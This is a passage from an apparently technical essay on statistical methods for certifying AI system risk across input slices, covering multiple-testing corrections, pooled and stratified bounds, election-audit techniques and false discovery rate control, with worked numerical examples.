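Suppose slice A has 3,000 clean inputs and an uncorrected bound of 0.1%, while slice B has 300 and an uncorrected bound of 0.99%. The developer can say with 95% confidence that neither risk exceeds 0.99%, but can't state both bounds together at that confidence. The joint claim is false if either bound is too low, and whether a bound is too low depends on the data, so the first step fails again. Averaging uncorrected bounds causes a related problem.

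### Failing to detect harm

Some testers reverse the burden of proof and approve a system unless the data show that some slice is unsafe, so a shortage of data helps the system pass. In the running example, an uncorrected test would flag a slice only after seven failures in 300 inputs. With a Bonferroni correction for 20 slices, it would take ten. A slice that failed on nine inputs, a rate three times the limit, would then count as having no detected harm.

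A correction for multiple tests protects whoever would be harmed if the starting assumption were wrongly rejected. That means users if each slice is assumed unsafe, and the developer if each slice is assumed safe. In the second case, the correction also makes approval easier as the number of slices grows.

Zhang and colleagues measured this effect by simulating an update that slightly exceeded the tolerance in one slice. With 512 test inputs per slice, the reversed rule released the harmful update in 92.7% of trials with one slice and 99.7% with 32. Checking only whether the observed averages were within the tolerance released it about 41% of the time.

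### The price in power

The *power* of a test is the probability that a safe system passes. If each safe slice passes with probability 95% and the tests are independent, all 20 slices pass only 0.95^20 ≈ 36% of the time. A safe system would then fail almost two times out of three.

Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, faced this problem at Spotify, where a new feature must not harm any of several "guardrail" measures, such as listening time. With ten independent measures and 80% power for each, a harmless feature passes all ten less than 11% of the time. They keep the error allowance unchanged and divide the permitted probability of wrongly failing a good product by the number of tests. For a 95% chance that all 20 slices pass, each slice needs a 99.75% chance of passing.

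The running example is far from this standard. If every slice had a risk of 0.1%, a tenth of the limit, and we tested 300 inputs per slice, every result would be clean in only about one of 400 attempts. For a 95% chance that all 6,000 results are clean, the risk would have to be below about one in 117,000.

A sensible design uses a larger sample and tolerates a few failures. A slice can have up to four failures in 913 inputs and still meet the 1% limit at 95% confidence. If every slice has a risk of 0.1%, the probability that all 20 pass is just over 95%. This design takes 18,260 inputs in all, about three times as many as the running example. To test one slice alone with at least the same power, the developer would need 628 inputs and could tolerate two failures.

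Zhang and colleagues derive a general formula for graded scores. Let β be the permitted probability that a good system fails, W the width of the range of possible score differences, and γ the margin by which the system beats its tolerance. With Hoeffding's inequality, it is enough to have

n ≥ (W²/(2γ²)) × (√ln(1/δ) + √ln(K/β))²

inputs in each slice. The number of slices K appears beside β and not beside δ, so it affects the chance of passing but not the safety of a pass. With both δ and β at 5%, going from one slice to 20 increases the data needed per slice by 46%. Dividing δ by 20 as well would double it.

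Small slices can make a pass impossible. Zhang and colleagues also tried their method on small networks that recognise handwritten digits, with 35–37 test images per class and a tolerance of three percentage points. Every proposed update failed. At a 5% allowance, Hoeffding's margin for 36 such comparisons is 41 percentage points, so an update had to improve by about 38 points in every class to pass. The existing model was already right about 95% of the time, which left room to improve by only about 5 points on average.

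A developer can improve the odds of a favorable verdict by defining fewer, broader slices, but each slice then hides more variation, which makes the verdict less informative. Anyone who relies on the verdict therefore has reason to want a say in how the slices are defined.

### Refuting a vendor's claim

Cieślak and Czyżewski (2026) study the reverse problem in *The Price of Choice in Selective Prediction*. A vendor sells a classifier that can decline to answer, and claims that the buyer can choose a rule from a fixed menu under which it answers at least 90% of inputs and errs on at most 10% of those it answers. To refute this claim, an auditor has to show that every rule on the menu fails.

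The auditor tests each rule and rejects the vendor's claim only if all of them fail. If the claim is true, some fixed rule meets the standard, and the auditor can wrongly reject the claim only if the test wrongly fails that rule. The audit therefore needs no correction for the number of rules. In simulations with 2^256 possible rules, it wrongly rejected a borderline true claim at most 4.7% of the time.

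The sample size is another matter. Each rule in the main theorem accepts inputs whose confidence scores fall in any of up to J intervals. (The paper writes K for this number.) Let κ be the share of inputs that the classifier must keep, and γ the amount by which every eligible rule exceeds the permitted error rate. The number of labelled inputs the auditor needs is then of the order

N ≍ ((1 − κ)/κ) × J/γ².

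The sample size grows in proportion to the number of intervals and to the ratio between the inputs the classifier may decline and those it must keep. It also grows with the inverse square of the gap, so halving the gap quadruples the sample size. The formula omits constants and logarithmic factors and applies to large menus and small gaps.

The more intervals a rule can use, the easier it is to find a rule that leaves out most of the errors in the audit sample by luck but would do no better on new inputs. The auditor therefore needs more data to make such coincidences unlikely. If the classifier must keep 90% of inputs, the rules can differ only in which small part they leave out, so a rich menu of rules needs less extra data. In simulations with four intervals, the extra data needed for the menu was 4.4 times smaller at κ = 90% than at 50%.

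In the simulations with 2^256 rules, the sample needed for 80% power was 2,342 when one group of scores carried most of the inputs. Spreading most of the inputs over 256 groups raised it to 32,796.

Cieślak and Czyżewski prove that no valid audit can do better in general by more than logarithmic factors, even if the auditor knows how the scores are distributed. When the error rate is the same at every score, an audit can need far less data, roughly in proportion to the square root of the menu's richness. But a useful confidence score tracks errors, and in their tests on real classifiers, all 200 audits of each classifier found that the error rate varied with the score.

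The audit can refute the claim but can't confirm it. If it doesn't reject the claim, the auditor may have had too little data, and the buyer still doesn't know of any rule that works. To certify a rule, the vendor has to name it before the test or correct for having chosen it from the menu.

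## The average risk across slices

The bound of 0.99% on the worst slice also holds for the average risk, but it is a loose bound on the average because it allows for all 20 slices being as bad as the worst. The average, or overall risk, is

R = q_1 r_1 + q_2 r_2 + … + q_K r_K,

which is the probability that the system fails on an input drawn from all the traffic in the slices. An operator who expects a million queries a month and wants to know how many will go wrong needs this number.

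### Averaging the bounds

If each slice's upper bound has its own 5% error allowance, averaging the bounds with the same weights doesn't generally give a valid 95% bound. Suppose a testing firm reports a slice's true risk 95% of the time and zero the other 5%. Each report is a valid 95% upper bound. If the firm independently tests two equally common slices that both have a risk of 2%, the average of its reports is 2% when both are correct and 1% or zero otherwise. The average is therefore too low with probability 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%, nearly twice that 5%. With 20 such slices, the probability is 64%.

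Exact bounds on pass-or-fail tests perform much better than this firm. They usually exceed the true risk by some margin, and when they fall below it, the gap tends to be small. For two equally common slices with 300 inputs each and a true risk of 1%, the average of the uncorrected exact bounds is too low only if neither slice has a failure, which happens 0.24% of the time. But the developer can't count on this for every kind of bound. The two 5% allowances guarantee only that the average holds with probability at least 1 − 2δ, here 90%.

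Simultaneous bounds are safe to average because if every U_k is at least r_k, then the weighted sum of the U_k is at least R, whatever the weights. Spertus, Sridhar and Stark (2024), in *Sequential Stratified Inference for the Mean*, trace this method to Wright (1991) and call it unnecessarily conservative. In the running example, it gives a bound of 1.98%, which is higher than the bound on the worst slice.

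The weighted average of the simultaneous bounds is tighter than the uncorrected bound on the worst slice when a rare slice has little data. Suppose 19 slices have 3,000 clean inputs each, and the last slice has only 30 and receives 1% of the traffic. The simultaneous bounds are 0.20% for each large slice and 18.1% for the small one, so their weighted average is 0.38%. The uncorrected bound on the worst slice would be 9.5%.

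### Pooling the data

A developer who cares only about the average risk can ignore the slices, draw inputs at random from real traffic and compute a single exact bound. With 6,000 inputs and no failures, that bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/6000) ≈ 0.05%, about 40 times tighter than the 1.98% bound that holds for all slices simultaneously.

In the running example, the developer drew exactly 300 inputs from each slice instead. The same bound holds if the 20 slices are equally common in use. The probability of a clean record is (1 − r_1)^300 × … × (1 − r_20)^300, and for a given average risk R, this product is largest when all the risks are equal. It is therefore at most (1 − R)^6000, which falls below 5% once R exceeds 0.05%.

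The bound on the average risk is weaker when slices get unequal traffic but equal numbers of test inputs. If one slice gets half the traffic and still has only 300 test inputs, all the risk could be in that slice, so a test with no failures supports a bound of only 0.50%. When no failures are seen and δ = 5%, the bound is roughly three times the largest value of q_k/n_k, where q_k is slice k's share of traffic and n_k is the number of inputs tested in it. The developer should therefore test slices in proportion to their traffic, which here means 3,000 inputs from the big slice.

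Since an average can hide a bad slice, the pooled bound of 0.05% still allows a risk of 0.998% in one of the 20.

For graded harm scores, testers can apply Hoeffding's inequality directly to the weighted average. *CleanScore* (2026), a paper on auditing benchmarks, proves such a bound without a union bound over the slices. For scores between 0 and 1 and a one-sided bound, the margin is

√( (ln(1/δ)/2) × (q_1²/n_1 + … + q_K²/n_K) ).

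In the running example, the margin is 1.6%, the same as Hoeffding's inequality gives for 6,000 pooled inputs. The formula holds for any fixed mix and any sample sizes. *CleanScore* recommends testing more items in slices that have a large weight or varied results, and using pilot data to choose the sample sizes.

Textbooks generally suggest a stratified version of Student's t-test for testing the average across slices. Spertus and colleagues show that it can exceed its stated error rate when rare values matter. In their example, two equal slices each have 99% of their values just above one half and 1% at zero, so the true mean is exactly one half. With 50 draws from each slice, 37% of combined samples contain no zeros. The test then fails in the same way as the textbook interval for a single slice with no failures.

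### SUITE

A method from election audits keeps the slices separate during testing but assesses only their average. A *risk-limiting audit* checks a random sample of paper ballots and proceeds to a full hand count unless the sample gives strong evidence that the reported winner won. Miscounts in separate counties matter only through their total, so a large error in one county may not change the winner if the other counts are accurate enough.

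*Next Steps for the Colorado Risk-Limiting Audit (CORLA) Program* (Lindeman, McBurnett and colleagues, 2018) describes a simple version with two groups of counties. Auditors fix in advance how much of the tolerable error each group may contribute, and test each group against its own quota. A developer can do the same for slices by choosing a risk limit for each slice so that the weighted average of these limits equals the overall limit, and making the overall claim only if every slice passes. If the average risk exceeds the overall limit, at least one slice must exceed its own limit, so this is an intersection-union test and needs no correction for multiple testing.

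Levy and Perl propose a "risk budget" of this kind for a car's automatic braking system, with shares for glare, lens damage and sensor noise. They give sensor noise a weight of 1 because it is always present. The weights then add up to more than 1, so the total risk they calculate is a union bound over causes of failure, not an average over separate slices.

A fixed split of the allowed risk can reject a good system because one slice slightly exceeds its quota, even if another is well below its own. *Risk-Limiting Audits by Stratified Union-Intersection Tests of Elections (SUITE)* (Ottoboni, Stark and colleagues, 2018) avoids this by trying every split. For example, two slices might be equally common, with 300 clean inputs each. If the limit on their average risk is 1%, the two risks may add up to 2%.

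1. If the average risk is 1% or more, there is some way of dividing the forbidden 2% between the slices, such as 0.5% and 1.5%, so that each slice's risk is at least its share.
2. For each split, compute each slice's p-value against its share. With no failures, this is (1 − share)^300.
3. Combine the two p-values by Fisher's method, which compares −2(ln p_1 + ln p_2) with a chi-square distribution with four degrees of freedom (two for each slice). For two slices, the combined p-value is x(1 − ln x), where x is the product of the two.
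4. Keep the largest combined p-value over all the splits. The developer can claim that the average is within the limit if this number is at most δ.

| Share of slice 1 | Share of slice 2 | p-value 1 | p-value 2 | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2% | 1 | 0.0023 | 0.0165 |
| 0.5% | 1.5% | 0.222 | 0.011 | 0.0168 |
| 1% | 1% | 0.049 | 0.049 | 0.0169 |

The remaining splits mirror these, so the largest value is about 0.017 and the claim passes at δ = 5%. Averaging simultaneous bounds would give 1.22%, and the claim would fail.

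The proof is the same as Berger's, but with splits instead of slices. If the claim is false, the true risks determine at least one split for which both hypotheses hold. The developer can make the claim only if they reject that split too.

Ottoboni and colleagues allow a different kind of test in each slice. Colorado needed this because 98.2% of its voters lived in counties where auditors could compare individual ballots with the machine's reading, while the other counties needed a less efficient method. An AI developer might similarly use human graders in some slices and automatic checks in others. The tests must be independent for Fisher's method to work in this form. Testers who want to add data after looking at the results also need tests designed for that.

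SUITE is still wasteful when failures are rare. Fisher's method treats a p-value as if it could fall anywhere between 0 and 1, but a slice with no failures has produced the lowest p-value it can. If the average risk is at least 1%, the probability that both slices have no failures is at most 0.0024, a seventh of SUITE's p-value of 0.017. The loss grows with the number of slices. For the running example with an even mix, SUITE bounds the average at 0.46%, compared with 0.05% from pooling. A single failure in either slice raises SUITE's p-value to 0.085, and the claim fails, whereas 600 inputs drawn at random from the same traffic with one failure would give a bound of 0.79%.

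### Multiplying the evidence

Spertus and colleagues replace the p-values with bets. For each split, a tester starts with a capital of 1 in every slice and bets against the hypothesis that the slice's risk is at least its share, at odds that would be fair or worse if the hypothesis were true. The tester may base each bet on past results, but not on the result being bet on. If the hypothesis is true, the probability that the capital ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ, so the tester can look at the data and stop at any time.

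For independent slices, the tester multiplies the capitals and rejects a split once the product reaches 1/δ, which is 20 for δ = 5%. The average passes once the tester has rejected every split. This requires much less capital growth in each slice than summing simultaneous bounds. With 20 slices, a simultaneous bound built from bets excludes a risk for a slice only when that slice's own capital reaches 390. If all the capitals grow equally, their product reaches 20 when each has grown by 16%.

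The largest bet stakes all the capital on there being no failure. Each clean input multiplies the capital by 1/(1 − share), and the first failure reduces it to zero. On the two-slice data, the smallest product over all splits is about 416, equivalent to a p-value of 0.0024. On the running example, this bet gives the same 0.05% bound as pooling. A tester who expects some failures has to bet less and needs more data.

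Freestone, Leung and Vukcevic (2026), in *Risk-Limiting Audits for Parliamentary Majorities*, find that multiplying such capitals is uniformly more efficient than turning them into p-values for Fisher's method. They use it for a claim that falls between the average and the worst case. Auditors can confirm that a party won a majority by showing that it won enough seats, without certifying each one. In simulations based partly on India's 2014 election, this reduced the number of ballots inspected by a factor of almost a thousand compared with certifying every reported winning seat. Similarly, a developer could show that at least 15 of 20 slices are safe, without naming them, if the product of the six smallest capitals reaches 1/δ.

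Multiplying evidence across slices can work poorly when some slices provide little, because more evidence is then needed from the others. Turner and Grünwald (2023), in *Safe Sequential Testing and Effect Estimation in Stratified Count Data*, raise this problem for tests of a difference between two groups, and also try weighted averages of the evidence. For the average risk, the number of splits is often the harder problem. According to Spertus and colleagues, some betting strategies are impractical beyond two or three slices, though others can handle any number.

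### The price of keeping local guarantees

In *Target-Aware Sequential Inference*, Hait (2026) calculates how much wider the interval for the average risk becomes when testers also want a valid interval for every slice. Suppose J equally common slices share N test inputs. Each slice has N/J inputs, so its interval is √J times wider than one from all N. Averaging J intervals of equal width leaves the width unchanged, whereas in a pooled estimate random errors in different slices partly cancel. The interval for the average is therefore at least √J times wider when it is built from the slice intervals, and wider still once testers correct for needing all J intervals to hold at once. To detect a difference of a given size, they need on the order of J times as much data.

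Hait checked this by replaying stored results for two older open models on 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. Llama-3-70B-Instruct averaged 79.7% over the subjects, and Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct averaged 69.9%. Evaluators gave both models the same questions and stopped once the interval for the difference excluded zero. With pooled data, they needed a median of 305 questions for each of three mixes of subjects. With valid intervals for all 57 subjects, the best sampling plans needed between 23,985 and 30,385 questions, or 79 to 100 times as many.

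The sampling plan mattered far less. When the mix weighted subjects by their number of questions, testing all subjects equally took 33,085 questions and the best plan took 23,985. The best plan also depends on the goal. For a pooled estimate, each slice's ideal share of tests is proportional to its weight times the standard deviation of its results (Neyman allocation). If testers instead add up local intervals, Hait derives a share proportional to that product to the power 2/3, which gives small slices relatively more tests.

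Some claims between these two extremes are cheap:

| What the evaluators establish | Median questions needed |
|---|---|
| Llama leads under one chosen mix | 185–205 |
| Llama leads under every blend of three mixes | 285 |
| An interval for the lead under each of three mixes | 445 |
| Llama leads under one mix, with intervals for all 57 subjects | 23,985–30,385 |

Results were checked every ten questions in the first three rows and every hundred in the last. The sampling plans in the two middle rows were tuned on the full dataset. The second row is another intersection-union test, so it needs no correction for testing three mixes.

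This comparison shows how inefficient it is to add up 57 local intervals, but it doesn't establish that pooling beats every method that keeps slices separate. Hait did not run the betting method of Spertus and colleagues, which also avoids most of that inefficiency. The factor of 79 to 100 comes from one pair of models, chosen after their scores were known.

### Weighting by expected use

Software engineers have long tested programs against an *operational profile*, a description of how often each kind of input occurs in use. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) applies this to neural networks by dividing the input space into tiny cells. The overall failure rate is the sum of the cells' failure rates, each weighted by the cell's expected share of use, which is the formula for R with very many slices.

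Their main example was a classifier for points in a square. In the data, points with different correct labels were at least 0.004013 apart, so they divided the square into 250 × 250 cells with sides of 0.004, small enough for each cell to have a single correct label. They used the density of the data to estimate how often inputs fall in each cell, and random points inside the cell to estimate how often the classifier fails there. To combine the uncertainties, they assumed that all these estimates were independent, which they admit is hard to justify in practice.

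The method's 97.5% upper bound on the failure rate was 0.49%, but the classifier got 1.8% of the test set wrong, which should worry anyone who wants to use the method for certificates. One likely reason is that many cells contained no labelled data. In those cells, the method treats the classifier's own majority answer as correct, so a cell where the classifier is consistently wrong counts as almost perfect. The published numbers are also inconsistent. The stated formula gives 0.88% with the variance in the table, and gives 0.49% only if that column actually holds standard deviations.

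The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. With 250 cells along each dimension, the square needs 62,500 cells, a cube needs 15.6 million, and ten dimensions need about 10^24. For small images, Zhao and colleagues compressed the inputs to 8 or 16 dimensions and evaluated only the most frequently used cells, 170,000 for handwritten digits and 23,000 for photographs of objects. They gave no upper bounds for these.

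In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) built the method into assurance cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe, and tried it on simulated underwater vehicles and a real ground vehicle. In *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025) replace the tiny cells with domains of a language model's tasks, such as law and coding, and divide these into subdomains, such as Python and C++, with weights for expected use at each level. They treat domains as independent but use results in one subdomain to inform the estimates for others in the same domain.

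Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues use a Bayesian method that starts from a set of prior beliefs instead of a single one, so it produces a range of answers. It also predicts the probability of completing a given number of future tasks without a failure. This helps readers interpret an average risk, because even at 0.05% per task, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 independent tasks is 39%. The method is restricted to tasks that each start in a fresh session, which excludes agents whose tasks affect one another through memory or tools. Such agents account for much of what people now use these models for.

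### When an average of robustness scores is a failure rate

Levy and Perl want regulators to use two tools, RoMA and gRoMA. RoMA takes one input, such as a photograph of a pedestrian, and makes many slightly altered copies. For each copy, it records the network's highest confidence in any wrong answer. It then fits a normal distribution to these numbers, transforming them first if necessary, and uses it to estimate the probability that this confidence crosses a threshold. gRoMA repeats this for a random sample of inputs from a category, averages the results, and uses Hoeffding's inequality to bound the error from sampling inputs.

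An average over inputs gives the failure rate in use only if the sample contains inputs in the same proportions as real use and the alterations match those that occur in use. Zhao and colleagues similarly noted in 2021 that simply averaging local scores over a test set assumes that the test set matches real use. Levy and Perl weight the categories by expected use, but this doesn't correct the sampling within a category.

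gRoMA scores only inputs that the network classifies correctly before any alteration. Suppose a network misclassifies 5% of unaltered pedestrians and 0.1% of slightly altered copies of the rest. gRoMA's average is 0.1%, but the failure rate in use is about 5.1% if the misclassified pedestrians stay misclassified. To bound the failure rate, the regulator has to add a separate upper bound on the rate of errors on unaltered inputs.

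The assumption of a normal distribution is another weak point, because Hoeffding's inequality accounts for the random choice of inputs but not for a poor fit to the scores around each input. For language models with typing errors in their inputs, the scores often fail the test for normality. Levy and Perl report that the estimate was still within 0.17 percentage points of the true value in such a case. An error of that size is acceptable for a limit of 5%, but far too large for the limit of one in a billion that they adopt for the braking system.

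Some robustness scores can't be converted into failure rates. Dong and colleagues list measures such as the size of the smallest alteration that causes an error. The average of these sizes may help to compare two networks, but it isn't a probability.

### Inputs outside every slice

So far, the weights q_k have added up to 1. In practice, some traffic fits none of the slices, such as a language that nobody thought to test. If a share u of inputs lies outside and U bounds the average risk inside, the only safe bound on the overall risk is

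(1 − u) × U + u,

because the system might fail on every uncovered input. With u = 2% and U = 0.99%, the overall bound is 2.97%, or about 3%. The uncovered inputs contribute two thirds of it. No amount of further testing inside the slices can bring it below 2%, so the developer can't meet a limit of 1%.

Zhao and colleagues suggest treating their cells the same way, by testing those that make up, say, 99% of expected use and counting the rest as certain failures. They also mention giving the rest the average failure rate of the tested cells, which gives a lower risk estimate but assumes that rare inputs are no harder than common ones.

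Even a little testing outside the slices greatly lowers the overall bound. In the running example with an even mix inside the slices, the pooled bound of 0.05% rises to 2.05% when 2% of traffic lies outside. Suppose the developer draws 50 random inputs from that 2% and sees no failures. If the error allowance is split equally, the bounds are 0.06% inside and 7.1% outside, and the overall bound falls to 0.20%.

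The developer also has to estimate u. This takes a log of real inputs and a rule that assigns them to slices, but no grading. If 200 of 10,000 logged inputs fit no slice, the 97.5% upper bound on u is about 2.3%. The developer has to reserve part of δ for this estimate.

A developer can also keep the system from acting on such inputs. Levy and Perl want a monitor that detects conditions outside the certified domain and makes the car fall back to a minimum-risk manoeuvre. Uncovered inputs then count as failures only if the monitor misses them or the fallback fails. If the monitor misses a tenth of the 2% and the fallback always works, uncovered inputs add at most 0.2 percentage points to the overall bound. The developer needs test data from outside the slices to show that the monitor misses so few.

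## Allowing a known share of wrong certificates

An operator who plans to use the system in some slices and block it in others needs a list of the safe slices, which a bound on the average risk doesn't provide. Bonferroni can produce a list with at most a 5% chance of including any unsafe slice, but this takes a lot of data when there are hundreds of slices. The operator might instead accept a longer list on which a small share of the certificates are wrong.

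Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed a standard of this kind. They call each rejected hypothesis a discovery. Here the hypothesis is that a slice's risk exceeds the limit, so a discovery is a slice declared safe, and a false discovery is a certificate for an unsafe slice. If testers issue C certificates and F of them are false, the *false discovery rate* is

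FDR = the expected value of F / max(C, 1).

The maximum makes the share zero when testers issue no certificates. The false discovery rate is never higher than the family-wise error rate, because the share is at most 1 and is above zero only when at least one certificate is false. A Bonferroni list at 5% therefore also keeps the false discovery rate at or below 5%, but a list that meets a false discovery rate of 5% can have a higher family-wise error rate.

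### The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure

Let α be the highest false discovery rate that the operator accepts.

1. Compute each slice's p-value against the risk limit, and sort the K p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Find the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most kα/K.
3. Certify the k slices with the smallest p-values. If no k qualifies, certify nothing.

The thresholds come from an estimate of the share of wrong certificates. If testers test K slices and certify those with a p-value of at most a, on average at most aK unsafe slices pass. If k slices pass, the share of wrong certificates should be no more than about aK/k. The procedure certifies as many slices as it can while keeping this estimate at or below α. Benjamini and Hochberg prove that with independent tests, the false discovery rate is at most α times the share of tested slices that are unsafe.

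Benjamini and Hochberg illustrate the gain with a trial of a heart attack treatment that made 15 comparisons. The p-value for lower mortality was 0.0095, the fourth smallest. At the 5% level, this is above the Bonferroni threshold of 0.05/15 = 0.0033 but below the Benjamini–Hochberg threshold for the fourth smallest p-value, 4 × 0.05/15 = 0.0133, so only the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure supports the claim that the treatment lowered mortality.

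### How one failure removes 20 certificates

In the running example, all 20 p-values are 0.049. At α = 5%, the threshold for k = 20 is 0.05, so the procedure certifies every slice. The developer gains nothing from this, because the intersection-union test already uses the same data to support the stronger claim that no slice exceeds 1%.

If one slice has a single failure, its p-value rises to 0.198 and it can't pass. The threshold for the other 19 is then 19 × 0.05/20 = 0.0475, just below their p-values of 0.049, so they all lose their certificates too. Certifying at 0.049 lets through up to 0.98 unsafe slices on average, so the procedure's estimate of the share of wrong certificates rises from 4.9% with 20 certificates to 5.2% with 19, which is over the 5% limit.

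The drop is this steep because 300 inputs per slice are barely enough. With 304 clean inputs in each of the 19 slices, all 19 would pass. With 300, the developer can expect to lose every certificate, because all 19 slices would have to come out clean, and even with a true risk of 0.1% in each slice, that happens in only about one test in 400. At α = 10%, the procedure certifies all the clean slices as long as there are at least ten, which would give the same developer about 15 certificates on average.

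### Dependence between slices

The p-values are independent if testers draw each slice's inputs separately. They usually aren't if testers translate one set of prompts into 20 languages, as Gaikwad did with six. In 2001, Benjamini and Yekutieli extended the guarantee to p-values with a form of positive dependence. *Finding Distributions that Differ, with False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) relies on this extension to find groups whose data differ. The condition is roughly that a higher p-value in an unsafe slice must never make high p-values in the other slices less likely. Translated prompts may well satisfy it, but testers would have to argue that they do.

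*A Minimum Description Length Approach to Multitask Feature Selection* (2009) describes a correction that works under any dependence, which divides α by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K. For 20 slices this sum is 3.6, so an α of 5% becomes 1.39%. Each slice would then need 426 clean inputs, even if all 20 slices were clean.

### When some errors are tolerable

The case for this standard assumes that there are many slices, that the procedure certifies usefully more of them than Bonferroni would, and that a small share of errors does little harm.

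Large numbers of slices do favour it. If a share s of the slices have clean records, the number of inputs each one needs is about

n ≈ ln(1/(αs)) / limit,

and K does not appear. With 1,000 slices, a 1% risk limit and α = 5%, this comes to 368 inputs per slice if half are clean and 528 if a tenth are. Bonferroni at 5% would need 986. But if only one slice is clean, the two methods need the same amount.

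The procedure can't help a slice that has too little data to pass by itself. No threshold is higher than α, so with α at 5%, a slice with fewer than 299 inputs can't get a certificate at a 1% limit, however well the other slices do. *Finite Resources False Discovery Rate Control in Structured Hypothesis Spaces* (2026) had this problem in its search for prompts that distinguish good models from bad ones. With six comparisons per prompt, the smallest possible p-value was 1/7, so the procedure could not have selected any prompt at 5% or 10%.

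The harm from wrong certificates depends on how people use the list. Benjamini and Hochberg accept a share of errors when many findings support one overall decision, when researchers screen candidates for further study, and when doctors make separate recommendations for many subgroups. They say family-wise control matters when a single error is likely to make the conclusion wrong. The claim that the system is safe in every slice is such a conclusion. A list used to decide slice by slice where to deploy the system looks more like their subgroup example, but a wrong entry still exposes everyone in that slice to a risk above the limit.

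Goeman and Solari (2011), in *Multiple Testing for Exploratory Research*, give a narrower justification, that later validation should catch the false positives. This fits a developer who uses the list to choose slices for a second test or a closely monitored trial. If a certificate leads straight to full deployment, wrong certificates can be caught only after users have been exposed to the system.

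If 50 slices are certified and the allowed rate of false certificates is 10%, about five of the certificates may be false on average. If all 50 slices get equal traffic, a tenth of users are in unsafe slices. But the procedure limits only the share of false certificates, without accounting for traffic or severity, so the five could be the busiest slices or the ones where people ask about drug doses. Most of them are unlikely to be far over the risk limit, unless slices that risky are very common, because a slice with a 2% risk of failure would almost never get through 300 inputs without one.

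The average also doesn't show how errors cluster. A method that puts five false certificates on every list of 50 has a false discovery rate of 10%, and so does one that produces nine perfect lists and one entirely false list. If every slice is unsafe, every certificate is false, and the 10% limit applies only to the chance of issuing any. *Multiple Testing* (Hemerik, 2026) covers a stricter alternative, false discovery exceedance control, which limits the probability that the false share of a list exceeds a chosen value.

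### Sublists and padding

The 10% may not apply to one part of the list. Goeman and Solari point out that selecting a subset of the discoveries can raise the false discovery rate above its stated level.

Suppose a developer tests 100 slices at α = 10%. Ninety are so easy that they always pass, and the other ten are just over the risk limit. Benjamini and Hochberg's result caps the false discovery rate for the full list at 1%. The ten difficult slices each pass with a probability of up to about 9%, so the chance that at least one gets a certificate is up to 61%. Any certificate among those ten is false, so a regulator who looks only at them faces a false discovery rate of up to 61%.

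This also gives developers a way to game the procedure. With ten slices at α = 10%, a lone candidate needs a p-value of at most 0.01, or 459 clean inputs at a 1% limit. If the developer adds 90 trivial slices that all pass, the candidate becomes the 91st of 100 and needs a p-value of at most 0.091, or 239 clean inputs. Under Bonferroni, the same padding would raise the requirement from 459 inputs to 688.

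A developer who writes the list of slices can still pad it, even if the list is fixed before the test. Someone else could write the list, or the developer could put slices that answer different questions into separate families, each with its own correction. *Visible Reasoning Is Not a Universal Optimizer* (2026), a study of how prompting affects the code that models write for data analysis, uses separate families. It applies the procedure to its 252 main comparisons as one family and declares other families for its other questions.

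### Weighting the certificates

Testers can also weight the slices. *Subgroup Identification and Individualized Treatment Policies* (Xi, Huang and Wang, 2026) suggests weighted procedures for drug trials when there is a biological reason to prioritise some tests. For AI systems, a natural weight is the slice's share of traffic, perhaps multiplied by the harm a failure there would cause. The false discovery rate then becomes the expected share of the certified weight that lies in unsafe slices. In the procedure, the threshold kα/K becomes α times the share of the total weight held by the k slices with the smallest p-values. As before, the guarantee holds for independent slices, and the testers must fix the weights in advance.

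Weighting slices by their share of traffic removes most of the benefit of padding with trivial slices. If the 90 trivial slices together get 1% of the traffic and the other ten get 9.9% each, the lone candidate's threshold is 10% × (1% + 9.9%) = 1.09%, close to the original 1%.

But when errors are weighted by traffic, those in small slices count for little. A developer could wrongly certify a dozen rarely used languages and barely change the weighted error rate, although speakers of those languages are often the people that slicing was meant to protect. Weighting by severity avoids this only if someone is willing to quantify the harms.

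### Bounding the number of false certificates

Goeman and Solari reverse the usual order by letting the user pick any list of slices after seeing the data. Their method then returns an upper bound on the number of false certificates in that list. *Simultaneous Control of All False Discovery Proportions in Large-Scale Multiple Hypothesis Testing* (2016) explains that the bounds for all possible lists hold simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ, so the user can revise the list as often as they like.

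The bounds come from closed testing, the principle behind Holm's procedure, applied to sets of slices as well as single slices. Testers rule out a set only if the tests reject it and every larger set that contains it. The number of false certificates on a list is at most the size of the largest subset of the list that they haven't ruled out.

The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ because the test for the set of all truly unsafe slices wrongly rejects that set with probability at most δ. When the test doesn't reject the set, testers can't rule out the set or any part of it. The unsafe slices on the user's list are part of this set, so there can't be more of them than the bound allows.

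This can give a much stronger result on the running example than the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. Suppose 17 slices have no failures and three have one each. For each set of slices, the testers pool the inputs and compute a p-value from the total number of failures. This p-value is valid if they drew the slices' inputs independently.

| Set of slices | Failures | p-value | Rejected at 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|
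| One clean slice | 0 in 300 | 0.049 | Yes |
| One slice with a failure | 1 in 300 | 0.198 | No |
| One clean slice and one with a failure | 1 in 600 | 0.017 | Yes |
| Two slices with a failure each | 2 in 600 | 0.061 | No |
| All three slices with a failure | 3 in 900 | 0.021 | Yes |

The tests reject every set that contains a clean slice. The largest set they do not reject has two slices, both with a failure. The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that all 17 clean slices are within the 1% limit and that at least one of the other three is also within it. At α = 5%, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure would certify none of the 20.

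The result depends on the test used for each set, which the developer must choose in advance. Pooling works badly when one slice is very unsafe. With 30 failures in one slice and none in the other 19, the same method could only show that at most 12 of those 19 are unsafe, because the failures count in every set that includes the bad slice. More slices also weaken the bounds. *Discussion of "Multiple Testing for Exploratory Research"* (2012) describes their power as good for a few dozen hypotheses but deteriorating as the number grows into the hundreds, where the false discovery rate is most attractive.

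### E-values

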